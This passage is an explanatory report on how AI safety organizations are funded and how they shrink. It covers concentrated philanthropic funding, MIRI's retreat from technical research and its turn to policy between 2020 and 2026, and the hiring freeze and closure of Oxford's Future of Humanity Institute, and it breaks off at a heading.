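# Contractions, hiring freezes and stalled growth at AI safety organizations

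## How AI safety groups are funded and what it means for one to shrink

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Nonprofits, university institutes, AI companies and government bodies all do this work. The field has grown quickly since 2020, but some groups, including several of the best known, have shrunk, stopped hiring or closed in that time.

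A group contracts when its staff, budget or range of work shrinks. Who can cause this depends mostly on who pays the salaries.

### Who pays and who can cut

Nonprofits depend mainly on grants, and one funder gives most of the money. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, chiefly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. It gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running table kept by a small grantmaking platform. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, was next with $60 million, followed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with $35 million. The 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, so Coefficient Giving's share was roughly 72%. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026, or $1 billion out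 of $1.85 billion. Both percentages are rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and many entries are Manifund's best guesses.

There are also fewer donors than grantmakers. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, so a nonprofit with one grant from Coefficient Giving and another from SFF may be relying on his money for both. Coefficient Giving has been looking for other donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from outside Good Ventures that year, out of a total of over $1 billion for all its causes.

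Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source. This limit works as an informal match, because each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. If a grantee at its limit loses a dollar from a smaller donor, it also has to give up about a dollar from Good Ventures.

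An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, adds two objections to a single dominant funder. The first is that everybody then depends on that funder continuing to judge well and avoid scandal. The second is that an office that assesses $100 million grants is poorly suited to assessing $100,000 ones, which need different timetables and a different appetite for risk.

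A donor can shrink a nonprofit by not renewing a grant, even for reasons unrelated to the nonprofit's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023, and Manifund noted in November 2026 that the fund appeared to be winding down. Ten months earlier, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) had listed the fund as one of five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. An organization with only one or two backers may have to lay off staff if it loses one, while an organization with five can probably carry on.

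University institutes often raise money from the same donors, but the university employs the staff, signs the contracts and sets the rules for appointments. The university can therefore stop an institute from hiring while the institute still has grant money.

A safety team inside an AI company does not depend on donors, and it can shrink even while the company grows fast. Management decides how many people and how much computing power the team gets, which models it may study, and what it may publish. Management can also break up the team without laying anyone off.

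Government bodies depend on both the legislature, which votes the money, and the executive, which hires, dismisses and reorganizes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal office that tests advanced AI models, had an appropriation of up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that cleared a House committee in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year through 2032 and cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought $20 million too little for CAISI's many duties and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew that amendment and another to lift the cap, saying the right numbers were not yet clear. Congress must still appropriate any money it authorizes. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026),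 from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warned in November that the administration could still shrink, delay or redirect research funds after Congress appropriates them.

In Britain, ministers have more control over funding. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it, and the department sets its allocation. In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for four years, a 9% cut, to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, the last £60 million would buy what about £56.5 million bought three years earlier. The plan changed within a year, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute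 in October, half of the whole four-year allocation.

### Runway

Runway is how long an organization can operate on its reserves at its current rate of spending. A hypothetical nonprofit with ten staff, annual costs of $200,000 per person and $3 million in the bank spends $2 million a year, so its runway is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 years. If it hires ten more people at the same cost, its spending rises to $4 million a year and its runway falls to 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 years, or nine months, even though no funder has withdrawn a grant.

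Nine months of reserves is also less than it sounds, because funders take time to decide. SFF's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and the recommendations came out on September 30. A director who applied on the closing date with nine months of reserves would have had less than four left by then, and those would also have had to cover notice periods and severance pay. A second funder helps in proportion to its size. If it keeps paying $1 million a year, the enlarged nonprofit draws down its reserves by $3 million a year, so they last twelve months instead of nine.

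Longer grants are the obvious remedy, and the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has begun to make them. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes recommending more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. But a three-year commitment doesn't mean a group has three years of money in reserve. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million. This looks like the first of three yearly instalments, and if so, the other two depend on the funder being able and willing to pay when they are due.

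Having several donors doesn't protect an organization if their fortunes fall together. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that assumed Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that nonprofits were preparing to expand in anticipation of gifts. The runway calculation above applies to any organization that hires before it raises the money, and it may have to lay off staff if the gifts don't arrive.

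In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked roughly five people who know the field how likely a crash is, using the example of an 80% fall in the leading companies' value within two years. One thought the chance was "not that low" and guessed it might be above 10%. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's founding donor, hold much of their wealth in AI, which would expose the older funders to the same shock as the new ones. One respondent suggested that money for AI safety would matter much less if AI had stalled. That may be right about the field's needs, but organizations would still have payrolls to meet.

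### The forms a contraction takes

| Form | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | The employer ends people's jobs | A smaller staff, fewer projects, and colleagues who may start looking elsewhere |
| Unreplaced departures | People leave by choice and their posts stay empty | The organization, with gaps wherever the leavers happened to work |
| Hiring freeze | The group, or a body above it, makes no new appointments for a time | Everyone at first, then fewer people as contracts end |
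| Dissolution with reassignment | Management breaks up a team and moves its members | The people and their skills, without a common programme or a leader who can defend it |
| Change of mission | The organization takes up different work | The name, the money and perhaps the staff, but not the old research |
| Closure | The organization ceases to exist | Publications, former staff and sometimes leftover funds |

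A contraction often follows a hiring freeze. The freeze removes nobody immediately, but many researchers have fixed-term contracts. Suppose an institute has 30 people on three-year contracts, ten of which expire each year, and the freeze also bars renewals. Without dismissing anyone, the institute would have 20 people after one year, ten after two and none after three.

Growth stalls when an organization's staff numbers stay flat even though it planned to grow or has taken on more duties. If ministers or legislators give a government office more tasks while its headcount stays the same, the office has not contracted, but it can do less about each task than before.

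### Counting what is lost

Headcount is the usual measure of a group's size, but even that is hard to pin down. In autumn 2026 BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, listed 18 people on its website but described itself as a team of 20 on the same page, and its chief executive had given the number as 15 in September. Manifund, which collected these figures, counted 43 people on the AI-focused teams of the funder Coefficient Giving, or 75 with a share of its operations, communications and partnerships staff. If one article reported 75 and a later one reported 43, the fall could be due only to a change of definition.

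Even a correct headcount can mislead, because a group's capacity depends on its people and their skills, but also on money, computing power, access to models, authority and the freedom to publish. A team that keeps all its members but loses its computing power may have to drop its experiments. If a team's founder leaves and it hires a graduate, its headcount stays the same, but it may no longer have a research agenda.

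The size of a loss also depends on whether one is counting for the organization or for the AI safety field as a whole. If eight people leave a team of 20 and five of them go on to do safety work elsewhere, the organization has lost 40% of its staff, but the field has lost three people.

But moving takes time. If each of the five who moved loses four months to the job search and settling in, the field loses 3 × 12 = 36 months of work in the first year from those who left it and 5 × 4 = 20 months from those who moved, for a total of 56. The organization loses 8 × 12 = 96 months. From the second year on, those who moved are working full time again, so the field loses 36 months a year.

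The sum still leaves out any project that needed all 20 people. If the eight who left included the engineers who ran the team's experiments, the remaining 12 may have to abandon a programme that no other group is pursuing, and the five who moved cannot restart it while working for five different employers. Someone who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company counts as retained, but may no longer be free to criticize that company or publish all their work.

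The loss is also smaller if the organization fills the eight posts with newcomers to the field, and the field can even gain overall. But replacements take time to find and train. Coefficient Giving, explaining why it was in a hurry, wrote that organizations need "calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

### What the sources can show

Organizations' own announcements are the best evidence for dates, names and formal decisions. They are much weaker evidence for causes, since few managers will write that they ran a team badly or stopped believing in its work. They also tend to emphasise growth. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was "hiring aggressively", but on October 15 Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page. Coefficient may still have been hiring, because it also invites general expressions of interest and may approach candidates directly.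 Neither an empty vacancies page nor a confident blog post reliably shows whether an organization is adding staff. Similarly, announced funding may not have been paid out yet. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

Former employees can describe what an announcement omits, such as a refused request for computing power or a quarrel over priorities, though they often saw only part of what happened. Those who left angry have more reason to write about it than those who left for a better salary or a shorter commute, and some former employees have signed agreements that limit what they may disclose. A public resignation letter is therefore good evidence of why its author left, but weaker evidence about colleagues who left without making a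 statement.

Press reports based on anonymous sources are often the only way to learn of a decision before the organization confirms it, but readers cannot tell how close a source was to the decision or what the source hoped to gain by talking. Many of these reports concern layoffs that managers are still planning, so their figures are forecasts, and the number of people who lose their jobs can be smaller, or zero.

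Budget documents are valuable evidence because they are seldom written to explain a contraction, but they record plans, which can change. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and would not necessarily match actual spending. Philanthropic records also lag. Coefficient Giving's public database omits its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution. The 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026. This was not a cut in giving; staff had apparently re-dated or reclassified grants.

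## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: halted expansion and the end of a research team, 2020 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own history, it first aimed to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later concluded that it wouldn't. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and from 2013 to 2020 it worked mainly on technical alignment research.

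At the end of 2019, MIRI was expanding. In that year's fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight researchers in two years and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the research team to 20. It expected to add about ten more by the end of 2021. Its 2020 budget was $6.8 million, up from around $6 million, and it wanted reserves for 1.25 to 1.5 years, or roughly $8.5 million to $10.2 million at that rate. In April, MIRI (2020) announced a two-year, $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Together with the second half of an earlier grant, this covered about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

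By the end of 2020 the expansion was over. The cause lay in the research, which consisted mainly of two programmes.

### Agent foundations

The older programme, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of idealized reasoners. Its researchers ask what it would mean for any system to reason and choose well, and do not test existing AI systems. They hope their work will help future developers understand what they are building.

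*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) described the central difficulty. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees it only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller. A real robot is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot store a complete model of it, and its own parts can change or work against each other. It also has to predict its own behaviour, which causes trouble even in very simple choices.

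Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent is a computer program with access to its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x dollars, and if I take the $10 I get y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the $10 note is worth more, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

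The agent always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search for proofs. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof, compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent did not take the $10 and in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true.

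The agent can prove about itself that if P is provable, then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that a system able to prove this can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes the smaller note, which more thought wouldn't prevent because the proof is valid.

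Ordinary probability theory has a similar problem. An agent works out what would follow from an action by dividing by the probability that it takes that action. If it already knows that it won't, that probability is zero and the calculation is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant concluded more generally that an agent that knows itself well may wrongly judge a good action to be bad, avoid it, and so never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

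They grouped the open questions under four headings: how an embedded agent should choose, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can build a more intelligent successor that it can trust, and how it can keep its parts from pursuing goals of their own. Nobody at MIRI expected the answers to be a blueprint for a safe AI system.

### The engineering programme of 2017

The newer programme was meant to resolve the same confusions by building software. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, described its most ambitious aim in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) as a new foundation for optimization, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct it. The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks by adjusting millions or billions of numbers step by step until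 the system performs well. Soares worried that a system trained in this way could become very capable while pursuing something other than its training target, much as people invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for passing on their genes.

Much of the new work was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. Agent foundations could use only what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, but he believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. The plan for a larger research team therefore depended heavily on this programme.

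MIRI kept most of the results private. Soares believed that insights into alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. He also acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people and raise money, and would prevent outsiders from building on the work or correcting it. He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full.

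### The retreat of 2020 to 2022

In the otherwise confident fundraising post of 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he had hoped for more exciting results by then. A year later, MIRI (2020) published an update with his verdict that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

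MIRI had little to gain from telling its donors that its main project had failed, so its account is unusually good evidence of a cause. It is weaker evidence about the staff. Some left, some tried to rescue the programme and others moved to different experiments, but MIRI gave no numbers and did not say who was leaving or where they were going.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It supported both programmes on a smaller scale, argued about strategy with other people in the field, and helped set up a shared office for groups such as Redwood Research. Its spending fell 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. The 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic, so the underlying fall was probably smaller. Spending in 2022 was 21% below the original 2020 budget of $6.8 million. But the team did shrink, from its largest size in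 2020 to a low point in 2022 after "scaling back" (MIRI, 2025).

### Money was not the cause

Five months after Soares gave up on the 2017 programme, MIRI received the two largest individual donations in its history. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million and Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, gave about $4.4 million. Together the gifts would have covered about 3.7 years of spending at the 2022 rate. MIRI could spend only $2.5 million a year of the larger gift for four years, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. It therefore could not have spent the whole gift on rapid hiring, though the annual limit was still nearly half of the 2022 budget.

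New donations then dropped to $1.6 million in 2022 and $1.2 million in 2023, according to tax data in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, so the drop does not necessarily mean that donors lost confidence. In a December 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI explained that the earlier gifts and its reduced research ambitions had made a fundraiser unnecessary. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists net assets of $19.7 million at the end of 2023. The tax return in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows spending of $6.5 million in 2024, a rate at which those assets would last about three years. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to AI safety, cannot explain MIRI's retreat either, because the retreat began two years earlier.

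### The turn to policy

In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was "no longer our top priority" and that Malo Bourgon, a long-serving staff member, had become chief executive. Bourgon explained the reasoning in a strategy update in January 2024. MIRI would put policy and communications first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project if they later decided to.

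The argument started from the premise that too little time remained before AGI. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean 14.6. Bourgon thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that much of its work avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Some MIRI staff had also been more impressed than they expected by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023.

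Meanwhile, the public had turned out to be more receptive. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

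MIRI considered policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Its case for the new strategy therefore depended on comparing two small chances, and it gave no numbers for either. The evidence for the policy approach was also thin at that point. It showed that politicians and readers would listen, but not that governments would sign a treaty.

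Someone at MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. The dissenter accepted that MIRI could contribute to a short-term push for regulation but thought research was its greater strength in the medium to long term. This person wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers, work on how regulators could measure whether a system was safe, and aim its arguments at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies instead of the general public. The dissenter saw the agent foundations team's experience as a source of theoretical frameworks that could support regulation, but did not defend the team's research as it stood.

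### The departure of the agent foundations team

In its January update, MIRI said it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. Less than six months later, it announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team within MIRI, but they no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. The same newsletter reported the end of Superalignment, OpenAI's team for controlling systems smarter than people.

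MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it independent under fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity receives and administers money for a separate group. The sponsored team would have relied on donations earmarked for it, as AI Impacts, another research group housed at MIRI, already did. MIRI did not explain why it rejected sponsorship, writing in the newsletter only that parting ways "made the most sense".

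Whether money played any part here is a little less clear than in 2020. MIRI aims to hold two years of reserves, and earlier in 2024 it expected to fall below that level by December. It later projected year-end reserves of $16 million and 2025 spending of $6.5 million to $7 million, enough for 2.3 to 2.5 years. For illustration, keeping a team of five at $200,000 each would have added $1 million a year and reduced the reserves to between 2.0 and 2.1 years of spending, so the team did compete with new staff for the same money. But MIRI also turned down a sponsored group with its own donors, which would have cost it very little. MIRI's lack of confidence in the work therefore explains the decision much better than its finances do.

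Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, was blunter than MIRI, writing on August 8 that it had "eliminated" the team (Demski, 2024, *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*). He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, followed by grant applications and a job search. He set up a page where readers could pay him directly.

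Demski also wrote that MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he was never sure what. He thought secrecy slowed research down by removing feedback from outsiders. In 2018, Soares had expected the policy to speed research up significantly on net. Demski's is only one account, and he had just lost his job, but the failure of the mostly private 2017 programme fits it better than it fits Soares's forecast.

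### What the team's members have done since

The researchers kept working on the same questions. Demski continued to study when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve its safety properties, which is partly a question of when one intelligence can trust another. Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others wrote *Factored space models* (2024), a paper on how to describe cause and effect when some variables summarize others, as the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules. It builds on "Finite Factored Sets", a result Garrabrant announced at MIRI in May 2021, while the organization was regrouping.

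Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* followed in 2025. It concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities people posit to explain what they observe. Eisenstat argued that there are far fewer equally good ways to divide complicated data into concepts than there often seem to be. According to the plain-language account in *Elementary Condensation*, there is roughly a right answer to what the concepts in the data are, and any two agents that divide the data up well enough will agree on them. If that held for AI systems and people, it would bear on whether an AI system's internal concepts can match human ones. Demski wrote a long explanation of the theory, *Condensation*, for readers who did not want to work through the mathematics.

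Part of the credit for this paper may belong to MIRI, so it doesn't prove that the team did just as well without MIRI. Eisenstat may never have left in 2024. A copy of MIRI's staff page kept by Longterm Wiki still listed him under research in spring 2026, and MIRI was still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research at the end of 2025. MIRI's staff page has been out of date before, though.

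The group came back together in 2026. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would continue the MIRI team's research at Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched in June. They are building on *Condensation*, studying trust between agents, and looking for better foundations for game theory. The team plans to recruit experienced researchers first, then interns and junior researchers.

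Resolution has far more money than MIRI ever had. Coefficient Giving granted it $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on its hiring and need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant funds many kinds of alignment research, and the agent foundations team's share is not public. The team was attracted partly by the chance to use AI to speed up its work. Gillen was unsure how much this would help and had worried that Resolution's focus on automating research might also make AI more capable in general.

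### Was it a loss?

MIRI gave up agent foundations, the one of its two research programmes that had produced results. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion in the comments under MIRI's 2025 fundraiser post, called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He wrote that the research push "that didn't pan out", which he dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet but had resulted in essentially nothing. He apparently meant the programme begun in 2017.

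When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it had "strong reservations" about MIRI's agenda. It doubted that the approach was worth more than other research directions and found the technical quality hard to judge, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). It nevertheless followed that $500,000 grant with $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and gave more in 2020. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, now funds the organization the team moved to. Its support has been strong, but the grants went to whole organizations and may reflect respect for other work.

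The field seems to have lost mostly time. The team's best-known members still work on the same questions, but for about two years they had no shared employer that could hire and train newcomers. Several people offered to help. One reader had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, but changed their mind after talking to its members, because a group inside an organization with no hope for its work could not easily raise its own money or set its own agenda. This reader spent weeks trying to arrange a new sponsor and reported that the researchers had not yet settled on a leader or a common plan. Another commenter thought they shouldn't try to agree on a plan, since individual exploration suited the subject better. If so, the two years apart did less harm than it appears.

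MIRI's change of course may also have discouraged people outside the organization. One commenter on the strategy update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". Nobody has measured this effect. A newcomer who heard a research programme's longest-standing advocates call it hopeless could reasonably choose a different one, and would not appear in any count of former staff.

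### What a pause is for

A reader of the June newsletter on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, criticized the decision most directly. MIRI now wanted a halt to advanced AI, and the reader argued that the benefit of a halt is that people can use the extra time. The reader asked why MIRI would not even sponsor research on problems that somebody must solve before AI development can safely resume. Another reader added that delaying AI by a year achieves little if no useful alignment research gets done in that year.

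A MIRI staff member replied that the organization still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member still thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI's main aims were to make a halt more likely and to improve the world's understanding of the situation, in case somebody came up with a better idea.

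That answers the charge that MIRI had abandoned research altogether, but it does not explain why MIRI refused a cheap form of sponsorship to work that its own staff member thought worthwhile. The January strategy update contains a better defence. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humans at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first, for example by emulating brains on computers, and let the smarter people solve the problem. That would probably take decades, by which time a few researchers' output from the mid-2020s might matter little. The critic had anticipated this argument and replied that one would presumably want to give those people as much earlier work as possible.

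Much therefore depends on how long a halt would last. Governments and donors could rebuild a research field from nothing under a treaty that held for 30 years, but in an 18-month halt only teams that already existed would achieve much. A commenter on the January update similarly argued that brain emulation research should start growing before any pause, because a pause might be limited or fragile. MIRI campaigns for a long halt, but its fallback proposal, the off switch, could just as easily produce a short one. The case for keeping a research team is strongest under the off switch proposal.

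Gillen said in his announcement that his team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that work to delay or stop the race toward it should generally take priority over technical research. This is close to MIRI's view, except that he thinks some people should continue the research anyway.

### MIRI in 2026

By December 2025 MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a separate Technical Governance Team. The communications staff's main product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The governance team studied how governments could monitor the chips used to train AI, and drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of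 Commons.

MIRI reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable, but thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. When one potential donor asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the last several years, Sabien answered that MIRI preferred donors who would back a range of unusual experiments without detailed justification for each.

MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it needed to restore its two-year reserve. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $1.6 million in matching funds. Returning donors provided 62% of the $1.8 million, so many of MIRI's old supporters accepted the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, together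 about five times the shortfall.

MIRI had expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing. The new money brings this to $26.3 million, or 2.6 times as much, which MIRI rounded up to "roughly tripled". At the $8 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2026, the reserves would last about 3.3 years.

MIRI and its former team, now at Resolution, have separate managers and budgets but probably share their largest backer. Moskovitz provided about 61% of the $16.3 million in gifts to MIRI, and as Coefficient Giving's main donor he is probably also the source of most of Resolution's grant.

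MIRI has been hiring again. In December 2025 it advertised communications jobs at $80,000 to $160,000 a year, and it budgeted $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff in 2026. In 2026 it also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and published memos for policymakers, including one on China's willingness to negotiate over AI that it updated on October 13.

MIRI contracted between 2020 and 2022 and has since grown into a different kind of organization. Its $8 million budget for 2026 is slightly above the 2020 peak in cash terms, but it buys less after six years of inflation. The budget includes $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, now mostly on governance. MIRI grew by recruiting people with different skills, not by retraining its mathematicians as spokespeople. The agent foundations researchers took their skills elsewhere, so the field kept those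 skills and also gained the new recruits'.

Nobody outside MIRI can examine the 2017 programme or try it again, because MIRI kept the technical details private. Soares never determined whether it failed because the theory was wrong or because the execution was poor. Some of the knowledge may survive inside MIRI, since Fallenstein, who began the programme's predecessor, was still on the copied staff page in 2026.

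## Oxford's hiring freeze and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2020 to 2024

From 2020, the Oxford University faculty that housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) restricted the institute's hiring and fundraising. FHI wanted to keep growing and had the money to do it, whereas MIRI's own leaders decided to stop expanding.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with a three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. The institute studied big-picture questions about humanity's future, including existential risks, dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Donations rose sharply after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI that is more capable than people. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, wrote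 in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors.

Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important donor. Sandberg lists grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. Open Philanthropy's database lists eight grants to FHI, totaling $20.4 million.

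### How the freeze emptied the institute

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff were university employees, and grants had to reach a faculty account before FHI could spend them. Carrick Flynn, a former administrator, needed 308 emails to get one small grant into that account after the donor and the university had approved it. He confirmed the number in the comments under Pablo's forum post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In the early years at least, philosophers from outside the institute sat on the panels that chose its researchers.

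The faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) "starting in 2020", according to the institute's closing statement. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) dated the freeze to late 2020 and wrote that FHI could occasionally negotiate a brief exception.

FHI was unusually vulnerable to a freeze because most of its staff were on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg said that dismissing anyone at Oxford was "basically impossible", so short contracts were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who didn't work out. He guessed that about 30% of recruits were offered an extension. At that rate, an institute with 40 people on three-year contracts that couldn't hire would shrink to about 31 people after one year, 21 after two and 12 after three.

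The actual decline was less regular, because some senior researchers stayed and one large team left together. By June 2022 headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level, according to Ough. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a more personal essay, Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

More money could not solve this, because donors could pay for support but could not create university posts. A large part of the £13.3 million grant stayed unspent, which Sandberg blamed on the freeze and on the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments even before it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years, through the university, for FHI's early-career programmes, even though the freeze covered new research scholars. In November it gave $400,000 for administration and operations. According to Longterm Wiki, this grant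 went through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK, which may have been a way around the fundraising freeze.

FHI's administration shrank too. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's operations and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

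In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked for his computer back. FHI closed on April 16, 2024. It is unclear how many staff remained, but they included Sandberg, the philosopher Toby Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler.

### Why did the faculty do it?

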